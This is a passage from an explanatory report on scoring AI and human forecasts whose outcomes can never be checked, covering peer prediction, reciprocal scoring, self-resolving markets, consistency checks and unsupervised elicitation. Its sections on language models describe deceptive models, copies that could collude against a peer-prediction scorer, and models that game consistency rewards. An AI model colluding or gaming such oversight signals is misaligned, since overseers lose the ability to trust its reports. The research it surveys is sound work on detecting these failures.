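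Questions about what would have happened to a particular patient never resolve, so developers have no resolved examples to give more weight to. If long-range health questions were only scarce among resolved ones, developers could weight them more heavily, as the employment office did with its few coached claimants.

### Measuring the loss

A developer can measure how much is lost by training on the wrong kind of question. In Chandak and colleagues' results, training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised a model's score on other open-ended questions from −0.009 to 0.086, a gain of 0.095. Training on the same number of yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004, a gain of 0.013, or about 14 percent as much. This figure is rough because the test had only 207 questions and the two training sets also differed in subject. But if so little carries over between two kinds of question about current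 events, developers shouldn't assume that much will carry over to questions about the 2060s.

The same comparison would work for subjects. A developer could train one model on every subject except health and another on the same number of questions with health included, then test both on several hundred new health questions.

To test forecasts over long horizons, the developer would need a model with no information from after, say, 2005. After training it on questions that resolved within 90 days, the developer could test its forecasts for 2006, 2010 and 2025 and compare them with those it made before that training. Researchers have built models using only text from before a fixed date, but the ones that Qian and colleagues tested were small and did little better than chance even on facts from before their cutoffs. Even a stronger model could be tested against only one history, in which a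 single financial crisis or pandemic could determine many of the answers.

A developer could also test whether training a model to predict events improves its predictions of the effects of actions. The economics experiments that Vivalt used to test language models would suit this test if their results became public after the model's training. The developer would ask the model to predict the average effects in those experiments, both before and after training it on resolved news questions. If the training improved its forecasts of events but not of effects, it would give the ministry no reason to trust the model more on the mandate.

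## Scoring forecasters against one another

When a question will never resolve, people can still compare answers. If several doctors read a patient's file separately and all conclude that he needed the drug to recover, their agreement seems to be some evidence that he did. Peer prediction builds on this idea by rewarding an answer for how well it predicts other respondents' answers, so scoring doesn't require knowing the truth.

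Economists and computer scientists have invented many ways to score forecasters against one another. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 of them and recommends against relying on any yet, because few experiments have tested whether they make people more truthful.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest method rewards people whenever their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two strangers labeled the same picture and scored if they chose the same word. The game produced labels cheaply, but this kind of scoring gives players no reason to report anything that only they know. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx".

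The doctors would have the same problem. Suppose everyone agrees that a quarter of patients like this one needed the drug. If a patient needed it, 60 percent of doctors who read the file get the impression that he did. If he didn't, 20 percent get that impression anyway. A doctor who gets the impression should think it 50 percent likely that he needed the drug. The chance that a colleague shares her impression is then half of 60 percent plus half of 20 percent, or 40 percent. If she is paid for matching the colleague's answer, she should say the patient didn't need the drug, even though her impression is that he did.

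In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way around this. The organizer treats each answer as a forecast of what a randomly chosen colleague will say. A "yes" counts as a forecast of 40 percent that the colleague says yes. A "no" counts as 26 percent, which is the chance for a doctor who did not get the impression. The Brier score then gives these penalties for the doctor who got it:

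| Her answer | Forecast that colleague says yes | Penalty if colleague says yes | Penalty if colleague says no | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| No | 26% | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Her honest answer has the lower expected penalty, even though she expects her colleague to disagree. The same is true for a doctor without the impression, whose expected penalty is 0.19 for saying no and 0.21 for saying yes. Honest answers are therefore an equilibrium, meaning no doctor can lower their expected penalty by changing their answer while the others keep theirs.

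The figures in the table don't depend on whether the patient needed the drug. If the doctors based their impressions on his age, and age was irrelevant to whether he needed it, their answers could still be related in the same way, and the payments would then be the same. The organizer also has to know the 40 and 26 percent figures in advance, which Lehmann considers unrealistic for most uses.

### Everyone gives the same empty answer

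The doctors could also agree to say no every time without opening the file, and the organizer would then learn nothing from their answers. Each doctor would get a penalty of 0.07, compared with an average of 0.21 for honest answers. This agreement is also an equilibrium, because a doctor who broke it by saying yes would get a penalty of 0.16.

Real people find such equilibria. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game. The workers quickly settled on untruthful answers that paid more, while a group paid a flat fee was more truthful. Lehmann notes that the game was unusually easy to exploit, since players saw the possible payments and had many rounds to learn. Honesty took no effort, which favored the flat fee. But AI training also runs for many rounds, so a developer should expect the same problem.

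### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, spares the organizer from having to know what respondents believed beforehand. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share of people who gave it / share that people predicted),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. The reward is positive if an answer is more common than people expected. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

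Suppose a large panel of honest doctors reads the file. If the patient needed the drug, 60 percent say yes, although the panel's average prediction is only 33.5 percent. "Yes" then earns ln(0.60/0.335), or 0.58. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Answer | Earns if he needed the drug | Earns if he did not | Average for a doctor with the impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.58 | −0.34 | 0.12 |
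| No | −0.49 | 0.12 | −0.19 |

This doctor thinks the two cases equally likely, so she should say yes. She expects yes to be the less common answer, but still more common than her colleagues predict.

The method needs a large panel and a fixed list of possible answers. It also still allows equilibria in which answers carry no information. If everyone says no and predicts that everyone else will too, the answer is exactly as common as predicted, and nobody gains by doing anything else.

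Few respondents could follow the formula, so instead of explaining it, researchers usually assure them that honest answers pay best. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well whatever the payment rule. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would hypothetically donate 77 percent of their earnings, while people making real donations gave 44 percent. People who received the assurance before answering the hypothetical question said 47 percent.

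That is little help to an AI developer, because training responds to the rewards a model actually gets. Experiments in which people could see their scores are more relevant. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people received scores but no assurance, and they claimed to recognize fewer made-up names as the survey went on. In a study by Frank and colleagues, showing people their scores added little to the effect of the assurance.

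### Predicting the other team

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions such as how many lives a mask mandate would save. They divide forecasters with good records into two teams and pay each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to work carefully and honestly, their best guess at that team's median is their own best guess at the truth.

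They illustrate the risk with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They might say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modeling. All three numbers are equilibria. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, everyone expects careful forecasters to reach the same answer, and the prize is worth the effort, then 500 million is the only equilibrium. This solves the problem of laziness, but the careful answer could still be wrong.

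Forecasters may also leave out facts that they think the other team has missed. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding a certain article, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that they all miss it. But one person who finds the article barely changes the team's median forecast, so the reply works only if that person shares it and convinces most of the team.

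Their first study tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group was told that prizes would go to those closest to the true outcomes (Brier scoring), another that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third that winners would be chosen at random (the control group). The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale, where more negative is better.

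| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimates, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against the truth. It did slightly worse when people also had to say how high or low each quantity might go, and that difference was statistically significant. The two groups spent similar time on the survey and consulted similar numbers of sources.

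The 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the true outcomes, which gave them a strong reason to be honest. Participants had to predict the forecasts of people more skilled than they were. Lehmann points out that this differs from two equally skilled groups predicting each other, where a forecaster has less reason to trust the other group. The study supports scoring people against a trusted panel, but if a question's answer can never be observed, nobody can keep the panel honest by rewarding accuracy.

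### Agreement without accuracy

In the second study, 22 experienced forecasters worked in two teams that did not communicate. In August 2020, they predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies, two of which were bundles of others. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved had a correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecast was that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save more than 40,000 lives that year. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save the fewest lives.

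Nobody can check those effects, but the forecast of deaths without a sudden change of policy can be compared with what happened. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021, the forecasters predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, differing from it by an average of 15 percent.

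A forecaster can underestimate total deaths and still rank the policies correctly, so the baseline error does not prove the ranking wrong. Karger and colleagues compare the ranking with later research, which also found that limits on large gatherings did relatively little. But several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders helped, and the forecasters had ranked those as the best single policy. The orders in those studies were often less strict than the one in the tournament, so this comparison is inconclusive too.

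The correlation of 0.83 does not establish how accurate the two teams were, because it reflects everything they had in common, including any shared errors. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and the same news. If 0.83 is treated as an ordinary correlation and the teams shared no errors, each team's estimates would have a correlation of 0.91 with the truth. If three-quarters of the variation they had in common came from shared errors unrelated to the truth, the teams would agree just as closely, but each team's correlation with the truth would be only 0.46.

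### Markets that settle themselves

Forecasters who work in sequence can build on each other's information. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that does this without ever learning the outcome:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and report a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
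3. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome.
4. The organizer pays each forecaster according to how much their report improved on the one before it, as measured against the last forecast. The final few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

If the last forecast is r, a forecaster who moved the market from p to q receives

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Someone who raises the forecast from 50 to 70 percent earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80 percent and loses 0.17 if it is 40 percent.

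The flat fee is there because a forecaster could otherwise profit by misleading the next one. In an example from the paper, a forecaster believes the probability is 49 percent, and the next forecaster has almost no information of their own. For simplicity, the example scores the forecast itself instead of the improvement. An honest report earns −0.693. But if the forecaster claims 99 percent, the next one believes it and reports about the same, so the lie earns −0.055. If enough well-informed people make forecasts in between, their information outweighs the lie, and lying stops being profitable.

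Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium. If everyone repeats the same number instead, no forecast improves on another, so everyone after the first forecaster earns nothing from the formula. Uninformative answers therefore earn less than honest ones, unlike in the doctors' game. Everyone swapping yes and no is also an equilibrium, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider people very unlikely to coordinate on it.

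The proof assumes that all forecasters start from the same prior beliefs and that their private information is independent given the truth. The second assumption fails if, for example, the question is whether a mandate saves lives and every forecaster has read the same flawed study. Later forecasters would correct an earlier forecaster's lie, but they would not correct an error they share, so the last forecast would contain the study's error too.

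### Manipulating the final forecast

In an ordinary market, a trader who pushes the price away from the truth loses money to the people who correct it. The blog post *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) objects that if a market pays out at its own price, traders are not reliably rewarded for correcting a false price, so a manipulator might be able to set the price anywhere.

Closing the market at a random time helps limit manipulation. The post estimates that if 5 of 100 traders are manipulators, there is a 5 percent chance that one of them makes the last forecast, which determines the payments. A trader could also bribe others, but would have to pay many people because no one knows in advance who will be last. The 5 percent estimate is probably too low, because if an honest last forecaster trusts the earlier reports, their forecast will include some of the manipulators' distortion.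 The post also expresses doubt that traders will stay truthful if they are certain the real answer will never come out.

People do seem to answer such questions sincerely, at least in the laboratory. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, found that people traded in much the same way whether an outside event or the market itself determined the payments. They argue that traders take the question at face value because it is the one thing they all have in common. A larger comparison by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), also called *Self-resolving information markets*, found that the two kinds of market were about equally accurate on average. These experiments predate the random-closing design, so they don't test it, and they don't show whether an AI model would still take the question at face value after many rounds of training.

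### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question and explain their reasoning. A separate model, the scorer, doesn't have to decide which answer is right. It only estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. When the scorer uses model A's answer to predict model B's, model A earns

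ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the probability of B's answer from 1 to 4 percent, A gains ln 4, or 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.5 percent, A loses 0.69. The program repeats this for every pair of models and adds up the results. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often anticipate how others will get it wrong, so a good answer helps to predict even bad ones.

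If everyone gives the same answer to every question, seeing one answer doesn't help predict another, so everyone scores zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score, provided that the models and scorers share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. They call this assumption unrealistic. They also prove that honesty is nearly an equilibrium when priors differ, if there are many models and scorers and their priors are all drawn independently from one population.

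In the main training experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters was first made less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. It was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score, which was computed by a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the ratings of a judge with 7 billion parameters. The scored answers came from four copies of a model, only one of which was instructed to deceive, so most of the peers were honest.

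Peer prediction also did better at detecting deception when the models under test were much larger than the model evaluating them. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the evaluator. Qiu and colleagues compare the evaluator to a juror who can't work out the answer alone and so depends heavily on what witnesses say. A misleading witness then does more damage and gets a much lower score.

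Picking out correct answers is a different task, and there the advantage depends on size. This table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

| Size of scorer or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
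| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The largest judge did better than peer prediction with any scorer. With the largest scorer, correct answers tended to get lower peer prediction scores than wrong ones. The juror comparison explains why a strong scorer might gain little from other models' answers, but not why its scores would favor wrong answers. All the correlations are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. When Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy across subjects, the correlation was about 0.02 in the humanities, −0.56 in general knowledge and 0.80 in mathematics, whose problems have little in common with the ministry's question.

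They could measure all this because their 37,079 questions came from standard tests and had known answers, which the scorer never saw. They suggest trying several scorers on such questions and choosing the best. That makes sense, but a developer would then have to assume that the best scorer for exam questions is also the best one for questions nobody can answer.

### Collusion

The proofs cover the case where one model lies and the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four with one, two or three deceptive members. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a lone deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but deceptive models scored higher when they made up at least half the group. A 360-million-parameter scorer still favored honest models when half the group was deceptive, but its results were mixed when three of the four were.

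The method also worked in tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three model families, so it doesn't just reward the majority. But the deceptive models in these experiments were not trying to help one another. Copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. In a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group larger and more diverse, perhaps by including people, but describe this as a heuristic more than a robust solution.

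### Mistakes that every model makes

An honest model can still be wrong, and if its peers are wrong in the same way, peer prediction rewards the mistake. This is a serious problem for language models because even those from different companies learn from much of the same text.

Suppose trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, so a drug appears from the medical literature to raise the recovery rate by 10 percentage points when the true figure is 5. Ten models that learned from this literature all answer about 10. If one of them allows for the missing trials, it will answer 5 instead. Reciprocal scoring compares each answer with the median of the other models' answers, so this model's squared error is about 25 and the others' are close to zero. Training on this score would teach the model to leave out the correction.

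Adding more models does not help. If every estimate contains the same error b, plus an independent error with standard deviation σ, the average of n estimates has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

If models share an error of 5 points and each has an independent error of 2 points, a single model has an expected squared error of 29. Averaging 100 models reduces this only to 25.04, because the shared error remains. The models agree almost perfectly on a figure that is twice as large as it should be. Rewarding models for matching the majority's answer has the same weakness.

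If at least one model knows better, there may be a way to detect it. The talk uses a problem from the 1982 SAT, the American college entrance exam, which asks how many times a small circle turns as it rolls around a circle three times as wide. The correct answer is four, but the obvious answer is three, and the people who set the exam got it wrong too. Someone who knows that the answer is four can usually guess that others will say three, while those who say three don't expect anyone to say four. So if Alice can predict Bob's answer and Bob can't predict hers, she is probably better informed.

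This rule is easy to cheat if it is used as a reward. Alice could predict Bob honestly and answer the actual question at random, which would make her impossible to predict. The rule also needs at least one forecaster who knows the right answer. If every model outputs three, the rule has no difference between them to detect.

Developers can measure how often models share mistakes on questions with known answers. If two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 percent of questions. If both are wrong on 15 percent, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Nobody can measure shared mistakes about the number of deaths without a mandate, because the true number can't be observed, and the models will have learned about it from many of the same studies.

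## Checking predictions for logical consistency

An AI system can also give forecasts that contradict each other. Suppose the planning office asks a system how likely a severe drought is in the 2060s, and it answers 50 percent. In a new session, the office asks how likely it is that the 2060s will have no severe drought, and the system answers 60 percent. The two probabilities add up to 110 percent, so the office can tell forty years before the outcome that they can't both be right.

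This is a consistency check, a test of whether predictions on logically related questions obey the laws of probability. Unlike a backtest, it needs no questions with known answers. If F(P) is the forecast probability of an event P, three of the rules are:

- Negation: F(P) + F(not P) = 1.
- Conjunction: F(P and Q) can't be larger than F(P) or F(Q), or smaller than F(P) + F(Q) − 1. If the forecast is 70 percent for a drought and 60 percent for water rationing, the forecast for both must be between 30 and 60 percent.
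- Conditional probability: F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q). If a drought has a 70 percent chance, and rationing has an 80 percent chance if there is a drought, then the chance of both is 56 percent.

### The profit a trader could guarantee

Small violations matter less than large ones, so the office needs a way to measure them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The trader moves each price to a new probability. For each question, the trader then earns the logarithm of the new probability of what actually happened, divided by the old one. For a negation check, the largest profit the trader can guarantee is

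−2 ln( √(F(P) × (1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(not P)) ).

With forecasts of 0.5 for a drought and 0.6 for no drought, the trader's guaranteed profit is −2 ln(√0.2 + √0.3), or about 0.01. The trader earns it by lowering the price of a drought to 0.45 and the price of no drought to 0.55. If there is a drought, the trader loses 0.106 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. If there isn't, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second.

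Even a good forecaster's answers vary a little, so Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only if the profit is at least 0.01. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the trader makes a profit of 0.057 from them.

Consistent forecasts must obey many other rules, but a trader who can combine bets in any way will find every violation. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) traces this to a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which states that no combination of bets guarantees a profit if and only if some probability distribution fits all the forecasts.

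### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules on eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 that a program had written from news articles. All the questions had resolved after the models' training ended, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

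| Rule | What must hold | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P are equally likely | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | "P and Q" is within its limits | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Disjunction | "P or Q" is within its limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
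| Both together | P plus Q equals "P and Q" plus "P or Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Split | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional chain | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not Q", weighted by how likely Q is | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

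The conditional rule had the only correlation above 0.9, though its correlation was lower on news questions. The correlation for negation, the simplest rule, was positive on one set and negative on the other. One possible reason is that careless answers can pass the negation check. A forecaster who says 50 percent to everything passes it but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

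Each correlation covers at most 14 forecasters, several of them versions of the same model, so a value between about −0.5 and 0.5 could easily be chance. Better models also tend to do better at everything. The models' error rates on a general academic exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks. Paleka and colleagues also tried a statistical measure of violations, which had higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

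*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found a closer link among 15 newer models. The models answered 14 overlapping questions about stock returns on each of 100 occasions. In this test, prices stay fixed and the trader can bet a total of one dollar. In one case, a model put the chance of a small fall at 40 percent, a small rise at 38.33 percent, and either one at 81.67 percent. A trader could guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents by buying a third of a bet on each of the first two and selling a third of a bet on the last.

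The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The ranking by consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking by accuracy, although the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models' training data may have included the outcomes, which would make those models look both more accurate and more consistent.

The way the office asks its questions also affects how consistent the forecasts are. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's violations almost disappeared, so a check should ask each question in a separate session. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning, made the model's forecasts less consistent.

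A model can give very different probabilities for the same claim when the question is worded differently. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) asked small models about the same claims in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. For 13 percent of claims, Qwen2.5-7B gave probabilities more than 50 percentage points apart. Dragonevskiy shows how training can cause this. If 80 percent of authors who write in one style assert a claim, but only 20 percent of those who write in another style do, a model that imitates them perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80 percent in the first style and 20 percent in the second. Training on more text from the same authors would not close the gap.

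### Forecasts for 2028 and later

Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve in 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them. A typical conjunction check consists of three questions: whether the United States will pass a certain AI law, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy, and whether both will happen.

Chandak and colleagues used this set to test the 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on resolved news questions. Its average violation fell from 0.031 to 0.026, a drop of 15 percent. Their main text gives 44 percent, but the detailed results don't support that figure. Violations of the conjunction rule fell most, from 0.016 to 0.004. Violations of the negation rule rose from 0.043 to 0.063, about what a forecaster would score for giving an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite 74 percent. The model had become more accurate on questions that could be scored,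 so an overseer who relied on negation alone would have wrongly concluded that its forecasts had become worse.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years away. The guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar at all three horizons, compared with 0.2 cents for the next day's return. Paleka and colleagues expect the link between consistency and accuracy to hold over long horizons too, but nobody can test that until the questions resolve.

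### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistent forecasters tend to be less accurate, correcting their inconsistencies might be an easy way to improve them. Paleka and colleagues built a program that takes a question, generates a related one, asks the model both, and replaces the first answer with the price the trader would have set. If the model answers 0.5 for a drought and 0.6 for no drought, the program reports 0.45 for a drought. It can then repeat the procedure on the corrected answers.

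In tests of up to four rounds with GPT-4o mini, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program used, but not reliably on other rules, and they did not become reliably more accurate.

Moving inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent ones always improves their total Brier score, and Dragonevskiy gives a version of the proof. But the guaranteed gain is tiny and applies only to the total. In the drought example, the correction lowers the sum of the two penalties from 0.61 to 0.605 if there is a drought, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if there isn't. The correction makes the two answers consistent without adding any information about droughts, so if there is a drought, it has moved the forecast for "drought" the wrong way, from 0.5 to 0.45.

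### Consistent and wrong

Suppose the true chance of a drought is 10 percent. One system gives a 12 percent chance of drought and an 80 percent chance of no drought. It fails the negation check, and the inconsistency allows a guaranteed profit of 0.012. Another system gives 80 percent for drought and 20 percent for no drought, and derives all its related forecasts from the same false assumptions about the climate. It passes every consistency check, even though its forecasts are far worse.

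Predictions that pass every consistency check can still be wrong. De Finetti's theorem implies that some probability distribution fits them, but it could be any distribution. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150 percent, and who is perfectly consistent.

Consistency can still be useful for comparing models that nobody has trained to be consistent. A good grasp of a subject helps a model give answers that are both correct and consistent, so consistency is some evidence of correctness. Rewarding consistency breaks this link because a model can get the reward in easier ways than learning about the subject. Andrews therefore recommends penalizing inconsistency only alongside other training signals.

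Dragonevskiy's experiments show that training a model to be consistent can make it less accurate. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to judge simple facts, such as which city is a country's capital. In four runs, training also penalized it by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its answers. The typical violation on negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs collapsed. Probing revealed two kinds of collapse. Some models put everything at 50 percent, and others gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. On questions that required a chain of comparisons, models trained with the penalty averaged 70 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent for models trained without it.

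Dragonevskiy then weakened the penalty and added a Brier score for claims with known answers in the consistency checks, which tied part of the reward to the truth. Eight of ten runs met the standard for stability, and average accuracy on facts was 85 percent, slightly above the 83 percent without any penalty. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs still collapsed. The method also needs known answers to claims close to the ones that matter, and the ministry doesn't have those answers.

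Harder checks would help only partly. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary search for questions on which the model is likely to contradict itself, and Dragonevskiy trained a small network to do something similar. Such an adversary can stop a model from passing the checks by being consistent on only a few familiar rules, but it can't detect wrong predictions that are consistent with each other.

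### Looking for the truth inside a model

A model may compute the right answer internally and still give a wrong one, for example because it has learned to repeat people's mistakes. Some researchers have therefore looked for consistency inside the model. Methods that try to get true answers from a model without using any known answers are called unsupervised elicitation.

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced one of them, contrast-consistent search, in 2022. As Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, it works as follows:

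1. Turn each claim into two texts. Both ask whether the claim is true, but one ends with "yes" and the other with "no".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations, the numbers inside the network, at the final word.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. This removes the difference between the two words themselves.
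4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, to give the two texts opposite and confident scores.

If the scores are p₁ for the "yes" text and p₂ for the "no" text, the probe minimizes the average of

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The probe's penalty has two parts. The first enforces the negation rule, and the second penalizes indecision, because otherwise a probe could avoid any penalty by giving everything a score of 0.5. Scores of 0.9 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation have a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25. Penalizing indecision makes sense for settled facts but not for forecasts, since a probe that correctly gives an event a 50 percent chance gets the largest penalty a consistent answer can have.

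Reversing all the scores leaves the penalty unchanged, so somebody has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the direction that better matched the known answers in their tests, which can't be done for a question whose answer is unknown.

Internal coherence maximization works with the model's labels instead of its activations. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict one another and that the model finds easy to predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a version for large datasets:

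1. The model labels every example. These are pseudo-labels, which later steps treat as correct.
2. A program removes contradictions. If the model has marked both 17 and 19 as the correct answer to the same problem, the program keeps the more probable label.
3. The program divides the examples into several parts, keeping logically related ones together.
4. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other parts, uses that copy to relabel the part, and removes any new contradictions.
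5. It combines the new labels, trains the model on them, and returns to step 3.

Step 4 may remove a mistaken label that doesn't fit the pattern in the others. On small datasets, models trained on labels from internal coherence maximization have matched models trained on the true answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) presents a theory in which the method should work only if the pretrained model's expectations are already close to the process that produced the data. Otherwise the labels may share the model's biases, as answers can in peer prediction.

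### Other features that are consistent

The main objection to these methods is that many things besides truth are consistent. Suppose the texts mention Alice's opinion on each claim. If she agrees with a claim, she disagrees with its opposite. A probe that detects her opinion can therefore give one text in each pair a 1 and the other a 0, so its penalty is zero, and a probe for truth can't get a lower one. With ten claims, there are 1,024 ways to mark one text in each pair as true, and all of them satisfy the formula, although a simple probe can't represent every one.

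In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that contrast-consistent search sometimes finds a character's opinion instead of the truth. For the ministry's question, the probe might find what most published studies conclude about mandates, which would be as logically consistent as the truth.

Canavan and colleagues tested whether such features cause trouble in more realistic data. They tested contrast-consistent search directly but replaced internal coherence maximization with bootstrapping, which needs less compute. In bootstrapping, a model's labels from one round become examples in its prompt for the next. Earlier work had found bootstrapping about as accurate as internal coherence maximization.

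In one test, the methods had to pick which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The drop in accuracy seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model.

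Politics was a stronger distraction. The researchers clearly asked in the prompt whether statements by public figures were factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Most tests of these methods use equal numbers of true and false claims. Real data may be very uneven, and without the answers nobody knows how uneven. This can make contrast-consistent search fail. If every claim in the training data is true, "yes" is always the right answer, so subtracting the averages in step 3 should remove the difference between right and wrong along with the difference between the words "yes" and "no". The probe did become less accurate on mathematics when all the training solutions were correct. Surprisingly, it did at least as well as usual when they were all wrong.

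Canavan and colleagues also tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that was 99 or 100 percent safe. They scored each method by how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No method that learned from this data scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on labeled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

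The last test mixed mathematics with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. All of the methods, even those that did well at mathematics, were about equally confident on both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also reports that bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. The ministry's question does have a correct answer, but a model without enough evidence to work it out might be just as overconfident.

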